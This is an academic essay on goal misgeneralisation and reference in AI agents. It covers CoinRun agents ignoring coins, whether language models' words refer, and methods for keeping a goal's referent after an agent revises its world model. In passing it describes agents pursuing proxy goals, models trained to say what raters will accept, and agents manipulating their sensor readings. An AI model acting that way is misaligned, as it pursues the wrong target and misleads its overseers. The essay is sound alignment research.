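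In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but gets little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended.

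A simple success rate can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of them. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent on its way to the end often runs into the coin. The difference of 3.63 percentage points might be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent continued to the right past the coin and didn't seek it out.

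The agent might have learned to head for the tall wall at the end of the level, or simply to move right, rather than to seek the coin or the end itself. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues supported moving right over heading for the wall. They also found that the agent's *actor*, which chooses the moves, had learned a direction, while its *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect, had learned to value a location. There may be no single answer to what such an agent's goal was.

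Langosco and colleagues show how an observer could infer an agent's goal from its runs, using the same rule that Xu and Tenenbaum's learner uses to infer a word's meaning. The observer can't tell two goals apart from runs that fit both equally well, just as the learner can't tell from Dalmatians in red collars whether a word means Dalmatians or dogs in red collars. The agent's design acts somewhat like a prior on what it learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that rely on simpler features or bring more frequent reward.

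In CoinRun, agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level went for coins anywhere. This is to be expected when the candidate concepts merely coincide in the samples. A single level with the coin in the middle is evidence against "the end", whereas no number of echidnas can rule out "monotreme", because every echidna is a monotreme.

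Other games were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner relied on its location, and varying the location in training did not stop this until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from how the agent learns.

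They also built a game in which agents used keys to open chests and got a reward only for the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the ratio was reversed, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A key is an earlier link in the chain that leads to the reward, like the farm in Yudkowsky's example. A learner can therefore err toward either earlier or later links. Later links fit the labels better, but a limited learner may learn an earlier one because it is easier.

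Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level but not from the reward, because collecting the coin produced the reward in every training level, wherever the coin was. The agents had no other way to obtain reward, so these experiments could not show whether agents would use another way if they had one.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The agents learned from a game's pixels and rewards, and had no earlier concept of a coin. A model trained on human text starts with the word "coin" and much information about coins that doesn't place them at the end of a level. It might do much better in this game, but the experiments can't show that, or whether its word "coin" refers to coins at all.

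### Words with a history

Suppose some ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a logic student texts the same sentence to a friend. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a language model, a system trained to predict text, is more like the ants or the student.

The ants said nothing, but Luke said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. This false sentence was the only one Luke had ever read about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke can still refer to Peano because of the *natural history* of the name, which came to him from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model gets the name from the same people. The strings in its input therefore have a natural history too, though people often argue that a model can't refer because its input is only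 strings of symbols.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models refer. Kripke required a borrower to intend to use a name as her source did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. They think the kind of implicit intention young children have would be enough, but leave open whether models have it. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write normal messages about Peano, most people would say he was referring to Peano. This supports their claim that a speaker can refer without sensory contact with the world. The example is less helpful on intentions, because Izzy is human and presumably has them.

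### Why H₂O and not oxygen

In his 2025 reply, *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues that natural history can't be what makes a word refer to one thing and not another. He relies on Peter Lipton's account of explanation, which holds that "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?" and that the answer has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

Ostertag illustrates this with paresis, a disease that affects only people with untreated syphilis, and only about one in ten of them. If John has paresis but José and Maryan don't, we can explain the difference by saying that only John had untreated syphilis. That wouldn't explain why John got paresis when another untreated patient didn't.

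The same fact about "water" likewise answers one question but not another:

- **Why does "water" refer to H₂O and not to XYZ?** H₂O is part of the word's history on Earth, and XYZ is not.
- **Why does "water" refer to H₂O and not to oxygen?** H₂O is part of the word's history, but so is oxygen, because every sample of water contains it.

Mandelkern and Linzen chose the first sort of case, Twin Earth, where natural history determines the answer. Ostertag considers four ways to answer the second question too.

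| Proposed difference between H₂O and oxygen | Why Ostertag rejects it |
|---|---|
| Our use of "water" traces back to H₂O. | It traces back to oxygen as well, and both were present at any baptism. |
| We defer to chemists, who are disposed to say "water" in the presence of H₂O. | On all those occasions they are also in the presence of oxygen. |
| We defer to chemists, who say "water" only in the presence of pure H₂O. | Chemists also ask for a glass of water, which is not pure. |
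| We defer to chemists' scientific communications, in which they say "water" only in the presence of pure H₂O. | Something must explain why we defer to just those uses, and chemists vary even there. |

Ostertag draws on Michael Weisberg for the variation in how chemists use "water." A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a reaction will accept a normal mixture of isotopes. In an isotope-sensitive study, she means something more specific by "water."

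Ostertag argues that "because it traces back to H₂O" is a poor explanation even of the simple fact that "water" refers to H₂O, once everyone knows that the word traces back to oxygen too. The argument is a reply to anyone who would reject the contrastive framework and say that a theory of reference needn't answer every question of the form "Why this and not that?"

Ostertag's case against the chemists is weaker. They may disagree about which isotopes count as water, but none of them would call a cylinder of pure oxygen "water", so their usage distinguishes H₂O from oxygen even if "water" has no single precise referent. Ostertag could answer that, according to Mandelkern and Linzen, reference doesn't depend on an ability to tell the two apart. But they were discussing abilities that language models lack, and they accept that ordinary speakers defer to experts on elms and beeches, so they can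 include the experts' abilities in a word's natural history. The history would then consist of more than causal contact, and Ostertag would be right that contact alone doesn't select the referent.

The argument about oxygen applies equally to language models and to the first people who named water. If something about those people, or about later chemists, determined that "water" refers to H₂O, a model that borrowed the word would not have to determine it again. Ostertag's other doubt is about whether models borrow words at all, since he reads Kripke as requiring an intention at every step. He accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models had such intentions, or if reference didn't require deference to other speakers.

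### Borrowing without intending

The philosopher Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a language model can borrow reference without intentions or any other mental states. He agrees that a borrower must do something to ensure that she will use a word as others have used it. People usually do this by intending to, and afterwards, Koch thinks, they need only avoid forming an intention to use the word differently. A language model's design takes the place of the initial intention, because training makes the model use words as its texts do. The man who named his aardvark "Napoleon" chose to depart from earlier usage, and on Koch's assumptions a language model can't make such a choice.

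Koch extends this to kind terms such as "gold" and "money". He notes that someone who introduces a kind term may need a special intention to cover everything of the same kind as the sample. He considers this irrelevant to language models because they acquire their words by borrowing. On his view, models inherit people's solution to the qua problem, which follows naturally from Devitt and Sterelny's distinction between grounding and borrowing. Models also inherit whatever people left unsettled, so a model's "jade" would be no more definite than the usage in its training texts.

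The view has the strange consequence that inspecting a model may not reveal what its words refer to. Suppose engineers on Earth and Twin Earth had trained identical models on word-for-word identical texts from before 1750. One model's "water" would refer to H₂O and the other's to XYZ, even though the models would be the same inside. Koch can accept that, since Putnam said the same of people. But to learn what the word referred to, an engineer would have to find out where the texts came from.

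Part of Koch's method comes from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argued in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that existing theories of reference are too closely tied to humans. They recommend "anthropocentric abstraction", which means removing from a theory what is specific to human communication and keeping a more general pattern that other creatures could share. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories can apply to language models without such changes.

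Koch tries the method on Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it. Koch replaces this information, which for Evans consisted of beliefs and similar states, with statistical data about the words that surround the name in a model's training texts. But the data for a name like "Obama" have several sources, including both Obama and the journalists who wrote about him. Koch avoids this difficulty by using the dominant source of the information that the *writers* associated with the name. This gives the right answer, but it makes the theory depend on human minds again.

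The qua problem also makes it hard to know what to remove from a theory of human reference when applying it to machines. On a hybrid theory, Nana's namer named the whole cat because she thought of Nana as an animal. If we remove such thoughts from the theory because they may seem peculiar to humans, we also remove what selected the referent. Something in the machine would then have to select it, such as a restriction on which candidates the machine considers.

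### What fine-tuning selects

A model's internal states might also be about things in the world in their own right. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defend this possibility in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, with a theory similar to those of Neander and Ryder. On their theory, for an internal state to be about something in the world, it must carry information about that thing, and learning or selection must have given it the function of doing so.

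They think models meet the first condition through human testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. A model's training texts connect it to uranium in the same indirect way.

The second condition is harder, because the model's immediate task is to predict the next word, and success at this depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore appeal to further training with human feedback:

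1. People rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness.
2. A second model learns to predict these rankings.
3. Engineers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Whether an answer is true depends on how the world is, so they conclude that this training gives the language model the function of producing true statements.

But the raters are in the same position as the woman with the button. Facts influence training only through the raters' beliefs, their rankings and the second model's predictions. If the raters share a mistake, training rewards the model for repeating it. So it is unclear whether the model acquires the function of saying what is true or of saying what raters will accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters mostly prefer true answers *because* they are true, and that this explains why training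 preserved the states that track the facts. The reply is plausible for simple factual questions but harder to apply where raters can't check the answers.

Giving a model images doesn't solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a system rewarded in training for matching pictures with captions. It could do this by detecting patterns in pixels and words, and they see no obvious source for a function involving the things in the pictures. By contrast, they think a model trained only on the moves of a board game may come to represent the board, because tracking the pieces helps it predict legal moves.

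In a recent summary of the paper, whose final version appeared in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics. These systems train on images, language and a robot's movements, and at least some internal states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that change the world in a certain way. This is better evidence of a connection to the world than captions provide, although something must still register whether the robot succeeded.

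They also suggest that if models' internal states do have content, it may not match human concepts. A model might track a feature that is useful for prediction but has no name in any human language. The candidates for what an internal state refers to would then include kinds that nobody has thought of.

### Borrowed words and labelled examples

A concept that borrows its reference from human words and a concept grounded only in labelled data leave different things to settle.

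| What could go wrong | Grounded only in labelled data | Borrowed from human words |
|---|---|---|
| Nested kinds, such as echidnas and monotremes | Negative examples or the learner's design must separate them. | Human speakers have separated them, as far as anyone has. |
| Features that coincide in the samples, such as the coin and the end of the level | More varied examples can separate them. | Human usage already distinguishes them. |
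| Links in the chain, such as the strawberry and the button | Every later link fits the labels at least as well. | The word refers to strawberries if its human users' word does. |
| The borrowing itself | Does not arise. | The model may fail to borrow the reference, or may combine several human uses of one word. |

If Koch is right, borrowing has clear advantages, but it settles only what the *word* refers to. Suppose engineers use the woman's button to train a language model to fetch strawberries. Its word "strawberry" may refer to strawberries throughout, and it may answer every question about them correctly. Yet the internal state that training strengthened, and that now guides its actions, might track whatever makes the woman press the button. The model's goal would then be about something other than strawberries, even though it had a good concept of them.

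To find out which state guides it, the engineers would need a case in which one occurs without the other, such as a convincing plastic strawberry. Someone other than the woman would have to know it was plastic.

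## Whether keeping the referent after model revision needs sortal information

Engineers can use a convincing plastic strawberry to test which state guides a system now, but this test can't show what the system's goal will be about once it has replaced its model of the world. Referent preservation, the policy of keeping each goal term on its old referent, is meant to handle that change. Pärnpuu (2016) reports in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that Yudkowsky similarly wants the agent to optimise for the same external facts while it changes how it represents them.

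An agent that tries to keep a concept's referent after revising its model may find that several things in the new model could be the old referent, even though the policy seems to need no description.

### The collapse argument

One can argue from this that referent preservation collapses into a hybrid policy:

1. The samples that grounded the goal term fit several candidate referents.
2. The new model separates some candidates that the old model treated as one.
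3. Some plans serve one candidate better than another, so the agent has to choose a candidate.
4. Only information about the sort of thing the term was for can settle the choice.
5. That information is a description.
6. So referent preservation relies on causal contact together with a description, as hybrid theories do.

The second step does not hold for every revision. A new theory of quarks, for example, will probably not bear on the difference between echidnas and monotremes. When a revision does separate the candidates, different philosophers would reject different steps of the argument.

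| Step | Who could deny it | What they would say instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Koch | If the agent borrowed the word from people, the word has the referent they gave it, whatever the agent's own samples fit. |
| 3 | Anyone who treats the referent as uncertain | The agent has to choose a plan, which it can do without choosing a candidate. |
| 4 | Reinikainen, Lewis | The kind that best explains the samples, or the most natural kind, is the referent. |
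| 4 | Field, LaPorte | No information can settle the choice, because earlier use left it open. |
| 5 | Miller, Ryder, Goodman | The information can be in an ability, in the way a cell learned, or in a tracking procedure. |
| 6 | Devitt | A description that helps the agent find the referent need not be what made the term refer to it. |

Iikawa and Sasaki could accept the whole argument, but on their theory the description comes from later theorists rather than from whoever grounded the term.

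Even if Reinikainen's objection to step 4 succeeds, the agent would need more than its samples. To apply his test for a super-explanatory property, it would have to know which features its old sensors could detect. That information is about the learner rather than about a sort of thing, so step 4 would still be false.

Step 5 is true only if "sortal information" means a description that the agent holds, and not a tracking procedure or an ability to recognise echidnas. But if that ability was part of the old model, the agent will lose it in the revision unless somebody keeps a copy.

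### What the description would be for

Step 6 could mean any of three things:

- A description helps to make it the case that the term refers to one thing and not another (the constitutive claim).
- The agent needs a description as evidence, to find out what the term refers to (the evidential claim).
- The agent's designers have to write a description into the policy (the design claim).

Suppose a man's will leaves his house to his father, whom he never met. Biology alone determines who his father is. The executors will need descriptions to find him, such as the name on a birth certificate, but the will doesn't have to include them. So the constitutive claim is false of fatherhood, though the evidential one is true.

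The collapse argument is about an agent that has to find something out, so at most it supports the evidential claim. Reaching the constitutive claim would also require that nothing except a description could have made the term refer to one candidate. Suppose the agent finds an old order in which its designers asked a photo agency for pictures of "echidnas, any species". The order is good evidence of what the term refers to. But if a clerk had miscopied it, the agent would be misled about the referent without the referent itself changing.

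Even the evidential claim is a little too strong. The agent could ask its designers to sort some new photographs, and their choices would be evidence without being a description. The agent still needs some evidence beyond the samples, because the samples fit echidnas and monotremes equally well.

### Whether "whatever caused these uses" is a description

The design claim is harder to dismiss, because the words "my father" in the will are a description. A similar policy for an agent would keep "echidna" referring to whatever caused the word's original uses. Designers who wrote this policy would be using a description, even though it doesn't mention spines.

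Causal descriptivists think that ordinary names work in this way. Its defenders include Kroon, in *Causal descriptivism*, and David Lewis. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, gives the general form of the description that speakers supposedly associate with a name:

the entity standing in relation R to my current use of the name "N"

Here R is whatever relation connects a name with its bearer on the causal theory. Someone who knows nothing else about Peano can still think of him as the man she has heard of under that name, so her ignorance no longer refutes the description theory. In *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, Devitt (2021) recalls first hearing the idea from Robert Nozick in 1970, after giving a graduate talk that proposed a causal theory.

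Devitt has two objections, which he and Sterelny also made in their textbook. The first is that speakers would have to know that R connects the name to its bearer, and not even causal theorists should claim to have discovered what R is. The second is that the description is redundant. It picks out Peano only if the name already stands in R to him, and then R is enough to explain the reference. Soames similarly argues that the description fits the right man only because some other process has already determined whom the name refers to.

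These objections are convincing when applied to people. A speaker doesn't need a theory of reference to refer to Peano, and a speaker with a false theory still refers to him, because her use of his name doesn't depend on it. But an agent that follows a written policy does depend on the theory in the policy. If the designers are wrong about R, the agent will move its goal to the wrong thing. Devitt's first objection then gives designers a reason for caution, since they would be relying on a relation that nobody has managed to specify.

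"Whatever caused these uses" is not specific enough, because the camera, the photographs and the person who labelled them also helped to cause the uses, much as the button did in Yudkowsky's strawberry example. To exclude them, the designers would have to write something like "the animal in front of the camera", and "animal" is a sortal.

Designers might avoid writing a description by building in a procedure. Devitt holds that someone who has borrowed a name uses an ability that is in fact grounded in the bearer, and need not know that she borrowed it. An agent could similarly keep a copy of the network that learned to recognise echidnas, and attach its goal to whatever in the new model would activate that network. Nobody would have written a description, so the design claim is false as it stands. But the network would also respond to a good plastic echidna, and it would classify unfamiliar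 animals by whatever features it had learned. Designers would still have to choose a procedure, and different procedures will keep different candidates as the referent.

Another weakness of a written policy is that it contains the word "caused", which the agent might also come to understand differently. Putnam raised a related objection, that a causal theory of reference just adds more sentences, in which the word "causes" needs interpreting as much as "cat" does. Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, replies that causation itself fixes reference, rather than anyone's theory about causation, and that "cause" gets its referent in the same way as "cat". This is a good answer to what makes words refer, but it doesn't help an agent that has just adopted a physics without causes and has to work out how to apply its policy.

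In the same paper, Devitt suggested that reference matters because it helps explain what people do. A woman strokes Nana because she has a thought about cats, and interpreting that thought as being about dogs would not explain the stroking. Perhaps the agent could work out what "echidna" referred to from its own past behaviour. This would rule out dogs, since the agent never tried to protect any. But if every animal it protected was a short-beaked echidna, its behaviour fits all the nested candidates equally well.

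### Translating a goal by its role

Designers could also let the agent translate its goal by comparing the two models. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) gives a method for this.

In de Blanc's setting, a model consists of a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading with some probability. Let T be the table of probabilities for moving between states after a given action, and S the table of probabilities for sensor readings, with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The goal is a utility function U, which gives each old state a number. The method then has four steps:

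1. Look for a function φ that takes each new state to an old one, or to several old ones with different probabilities, and a function ψ that goes the other way.
2. Adjust them so that each model can stand in for the other. To predict an action's result in the new model, for example, one should be able to translate the state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. In symbols, ψT₀φ should be close to T₁, and φT₁ψ close to T₀, for every action.
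3. Adjust them also so that matching states produce similar sensor readings, with S₀φ close to S₁ and S₁ψ close to S₀.
4. When the total mismatch is as small as possible, give each new state the utility of the old state it goes to. The new goal is U∘φ, that is, φ followed by U.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that there are five cells. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells. So the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

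If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, its new goal would have given that cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of 0.503. The 0.503 measures only how well the two states match, not the probability that the middle cell is the place the agent originally meant.

This method preserves a state's role in the agent's predictions, not its referent. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models. Suppose an agent on Earth wanted a glass of water, and its new model includes both H₂O and XYZ, which behave alike in every way the agent can test or observe. Both match the old "water" state equally well, so the agent would be just as satisfied with XYZ. On Putnam's view, its goal was about H₂O because that was the liquid around it, but neither model's tables record this. The corridor example can't reveal the difference because the role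 and the referent coincide in it.

The selecting factor is therefore similarity of role. The agent needs no sortal, but its sensors and possible actions have to stay the same because they connect the two models. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also considers defining goals in terms of sensor readings, which would not need translating. He rejects this because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent might manipulate the readings instead.

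### Looking for the usual cause

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a method that does depend on causes. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains the method using a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that change by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across empty space.

Imagine scientists who know nothing about cells. They have two sensors, A and B, and each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps. It actually does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B, and call it a "glider". They then train a model to predict the readings, which it does by simulating the whole grid of cells. They want to know what in this much richer model the word "glider" refers to.

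ARC looks for an explanation of why the model produces the pattern so often. Here, the explanation is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance with nothing in their way, and the rules carry them past both sensors. The scientists consider only explanations that account for at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data. A new case counts as a glider only if every such explanation covers it. Suppose another pattern, the acorn, also occasionally sets off both sensors and accounts for 0.01% of the correlation. An explanation that leaves acorns out still accounts for 99.99%, so acorns don't count as gliders.

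A full explanation might also include how gliders usually form. A glider from an unusual source would then fail the test, even though the scientists would want to count it. ARC suggests looking for the *latest* common cause of the two readings. In the strawberry example, this would exclude the farm, which is too early, and the button, which isn't a cause of what a second sensor detects. ARC is not sure this will work.

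If an agent has only photographs, the latest common cause of its observations may be the image file rather than the animal. Everything the agent detects in a photograph, such as the spines and the snout, reaches it through the same file. To pick out the animal, the agent would need observations whose causal paths diverge at the animal, perhaps a photograph and a blood sample.

ARC also applies the method to strawberries. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field should count, although ARC notes complications if no robot has picked one before. An atom-for-atom replica would not count, because its properties would occur together as a result of a copying machine, which is not the usual reason. ARC at first thought this result was a mistake but came to think it was exactly right. Similarly, ARC says, if you asked an AI to move you somewhere, you would not want it to kill you and put a perfect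 copy at the destination.

The comparison works when the referent is a person, but someone who wants dessert would be happy with the replica. The usual cause picks out the right referent only for some terms, and designers would have to know whether theirs is one of them.

### Variables that two models must share

A third method looks for variables that any good model would have. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study when one model's latent variables must have counterparts in another. (A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as an animal's species.) Suppose that the two models make the same predictions, and divide what they predict into two parts, X₁ and X₂. These might be an animal's snout and its blood. Two conditions matter:

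- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.
- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows the latent variable, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.

If a latent L in the old model satisfies redundancy and a latent M in the new model satisfies mediation, then M determines L. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, L = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so L has only one possible value given M. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions for conditions that hold approximately.

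Suppose the old model had a yes-or-no variable for being an echidna, which either the snout or the blood would reveal. If the new model's variable for species satisfies mediation, the agent can be sure that the old variable has a counterpart, because the species determines whether the old model would have answered "yes". This rules out many strange candidates, but a variable for being a monotreme would have had a counterpart too. Which kind is kept depends on how the old model grouped animals, and the theorem doesn't show that the designers' word referred to that group. Like de Blanc's method, this one can't distinguish water from XYZ if the two produce the same observations.

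The theorem also requires the models to make the same predictions, whereas agents usually replace a model because it predicted badly. The old and new models might still make the same predictions about snouts and blood, and the agent could then translate "echidna" even though it has changed its mind about other things.

### Twenty photographs of echidnas

Suppose an agent learned "echidna" from 20 photographs and has the goal of keeping the echidnas on an island alive. It then adopts a new model and discovers that 17 of the photographs show one species, A, and three show another, B. It thinks the term may have referred to A, to A and B together, or to all monotremes. There are two plans, each scored on how well it would achieve the goal under each reading.

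| What "echidna" meant | Credence | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 100 | 80 |
| A or B | 0.4 | 50 | 90 |
| all monotremes | 0.1 | 10 | 40 |
| Expected score | | 71 | 80 |

Plan X has an expected score of 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 71, and plan Y has an expected score of 0.5 × 80 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 80. The agent can therefore choose Y without choosing a referent, contrary to step 3 of the collapse argument. An agent that first settled on the likeliest referent, A, and then picked the best plan for A would choose X. If the other two readings keep their relative weights, X has the higher expected score only when the credence in A is above about 0.66.

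But the photographs alone can't have produced these credences. Suppose each photograph had a 5% chance of showing a B by mistake if the designers meant A, and a 15% chance of showing a B if they meant A or B. The chance of exactly three Bs in 20 photographs is then about 6% in the first case and 24% in the second. To slightly favour A after seeing the photographs, the agent must have thought beforehand that A was about five times as likely as A or B. It might have thought so because people often name single species. This prior is information about sorts, although it is a probability instead of a description, so a weaker version of step 4 still holds.

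The theories of reference disagree about this case, and several of them don't give a definite answer.

| Theory or method | What "echidna" refers to | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Soames's account of kind terms | A, if 17 out of 20 is "nearly all"; otherwise probably A or B | X or Y |
| Devitt and Sterelny, if the designers thought "that animal species" | A, if the three Bs count as impostors; otherwise perhaps nothing | X or neither |
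| Stanford and Kitcher, with the platypus as a foil | A or B | Y |
| Reinikainen | A or B, if being an echidna best explains what the photographs have in common | Y |
| De Blanc | A or B, if both play the old "echidna" role | Y |
| ARC, with a threshold of 99.9% | A or B, if explaining A's features leaves B's unexplained | Y |
| Wentworth and Lorell | A or B, if the old model grouped them together | Y |
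| Field | partly each of the three | neither is definitely better |
| LaPorte | nothing more definite until somebody decides | either |
| Iikawa and Sasaki | whatever the relevant later theory selects | depends on that theory |

Soames imagines people introducing "water" for the property that explains the main characteristics of "(nearly) all" their samples. Nobody has said how many exceptions "nearly all" allows, and the choice of plan here depends on that number. ARC, by contrast, gives a numerical threshold. If A and B need separate explanations, an explanation that covers only A accounts for 85% of the photographs, so lowering the threshold from 99.9% to 80% would change the referent from A-or-B to A.

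### When the weights are not probabilities

If there is a fact about what "echidna" referred to, the weight of 0.5 is a probability, which the agent could refine by finding out more. If it learned the referent, it would choose X in the first case and Y in the others, so its expected score would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 90. That is 10 more than it expects from Y, so asking the designers is worthwhile if doing so lowers its score by less than 10 points.

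If Field or LaPorte is right, there may be no fact for the agent to find out. The designers could still answer the agent's question, but they would be making a new decision rather than reporting an earlier one. The agent might well want to follow that decision, but it could no longer treat its weights as the probabilities that each reading is true, because no reading would be simply true.

The weights could instead be the probabilities that the designers would choose each reading. These would be probabilities of a future choice rather than a past fact, and the agent could influence that choice by how it phrased the question. Or the weights could be the shares of the groundings that support each reading. If each photograph counts towards the narrowest reading that fits it, "A" gets 0.85, "A or B" gets 0.15 and "monotremes" gets 0. Plan X would then score 92.5 and Y 81.5, which would change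 the agent's plan, so it isn't safe for the agent to multiply by its weights before settling what they measure.

It could also avoid weights by comparing worst scores. Y's worst score is 40 and X's is 10, so a cautious agent would choose Y. But this still assumes that 40 is better than 10 whether or not the two scores come from the same reading, and somebody has to set that scale. If the scores counted surviving animals instead of measuring success out of 100, the readings that cover more animals could dominate.

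### When the retained sortal is false

Designers might try to avoid all this by storing a note with the photographs, such as "echidna: a species of hedgehog". But echidnas are not hedgehogs, and the agent might discover this when it adopts a better model.

The word would still refer to echidnas on the causal-historical view that *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* describes, but to nothing on a strict hybrid theory. The agent would then have what Pärnpuu calls a warrantless goal, like a system whose task is to find the sister of someone who has no sister. An agent that trusted the note and ignored the photographs would do worse, because it would look after hedgehogs instead of the echidnas.

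A less strict hybrid theorist could replace the false description with a similar one that is true. Putnam recommended giving past speakers the benefit of the doubt if they would have accepted a reasonable reformulation. He thought this let Niels Bohr's word "electron" refer to electrons even though Bohr's early description of them was false, but didn't make "phlogiston" refer to oxygen. Hao objects in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that Putnam never made clear what counts as reasonable. "A species of spiny animal" and "a small mammal" both improve on the note about hedgehogs, but they allow different candidates for the referent.

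Hao also discusses how much description a term needs. A description that is too rich will probably fit nothing after the next change of theory, while one that is too thin will fit the wrong thing or too many things. Even a list of what instruments detected may be too rich. For example, early physicists reconstructed the paths of electrons from cloud chambers and assumed that electrons have a definite position at all times, which quantum mechanics later contradicted.

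Hao proposes including the conditions of the experiment. Chemists can still produce oxygen by Priestley's method, so a description of what he did remains true even though his theory was false. Hao intends this only for unobservable things, but an agent's designers could do something similar by recording where each photograph came from, which camera took it, what the labeller was asked to look for and which other photographs the labeller rejected. Such a record is more likely to survive a change of model than the word "hedgehog". A record of a rejected platypus would also remove monotremes from the list, though it would not settle the choice between A and A-or-B.

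The agent can also treat the note as evidence rather than as a condition the referent must meet. Suppose its strong initial preference for A came from the word "species", and it then learns that the designers called any group of similar animals a species. If it now considers A no more likely at the outset than A or B, and keeps its credence in monotremes at 0.1, its credence in A falls from 0.5 to about 0.18, and plan Y's lead grows from 9 points to about 28. An agent that had treated "species" as a condition could not have made this correction. But the note can also mislead an agent that treats it as evidence. If the agent had trusted the note enough to raise its credence in A above about 0.66, and never learned how the designers used the word, it would have chosen plan X and done much less for the animals of species B.
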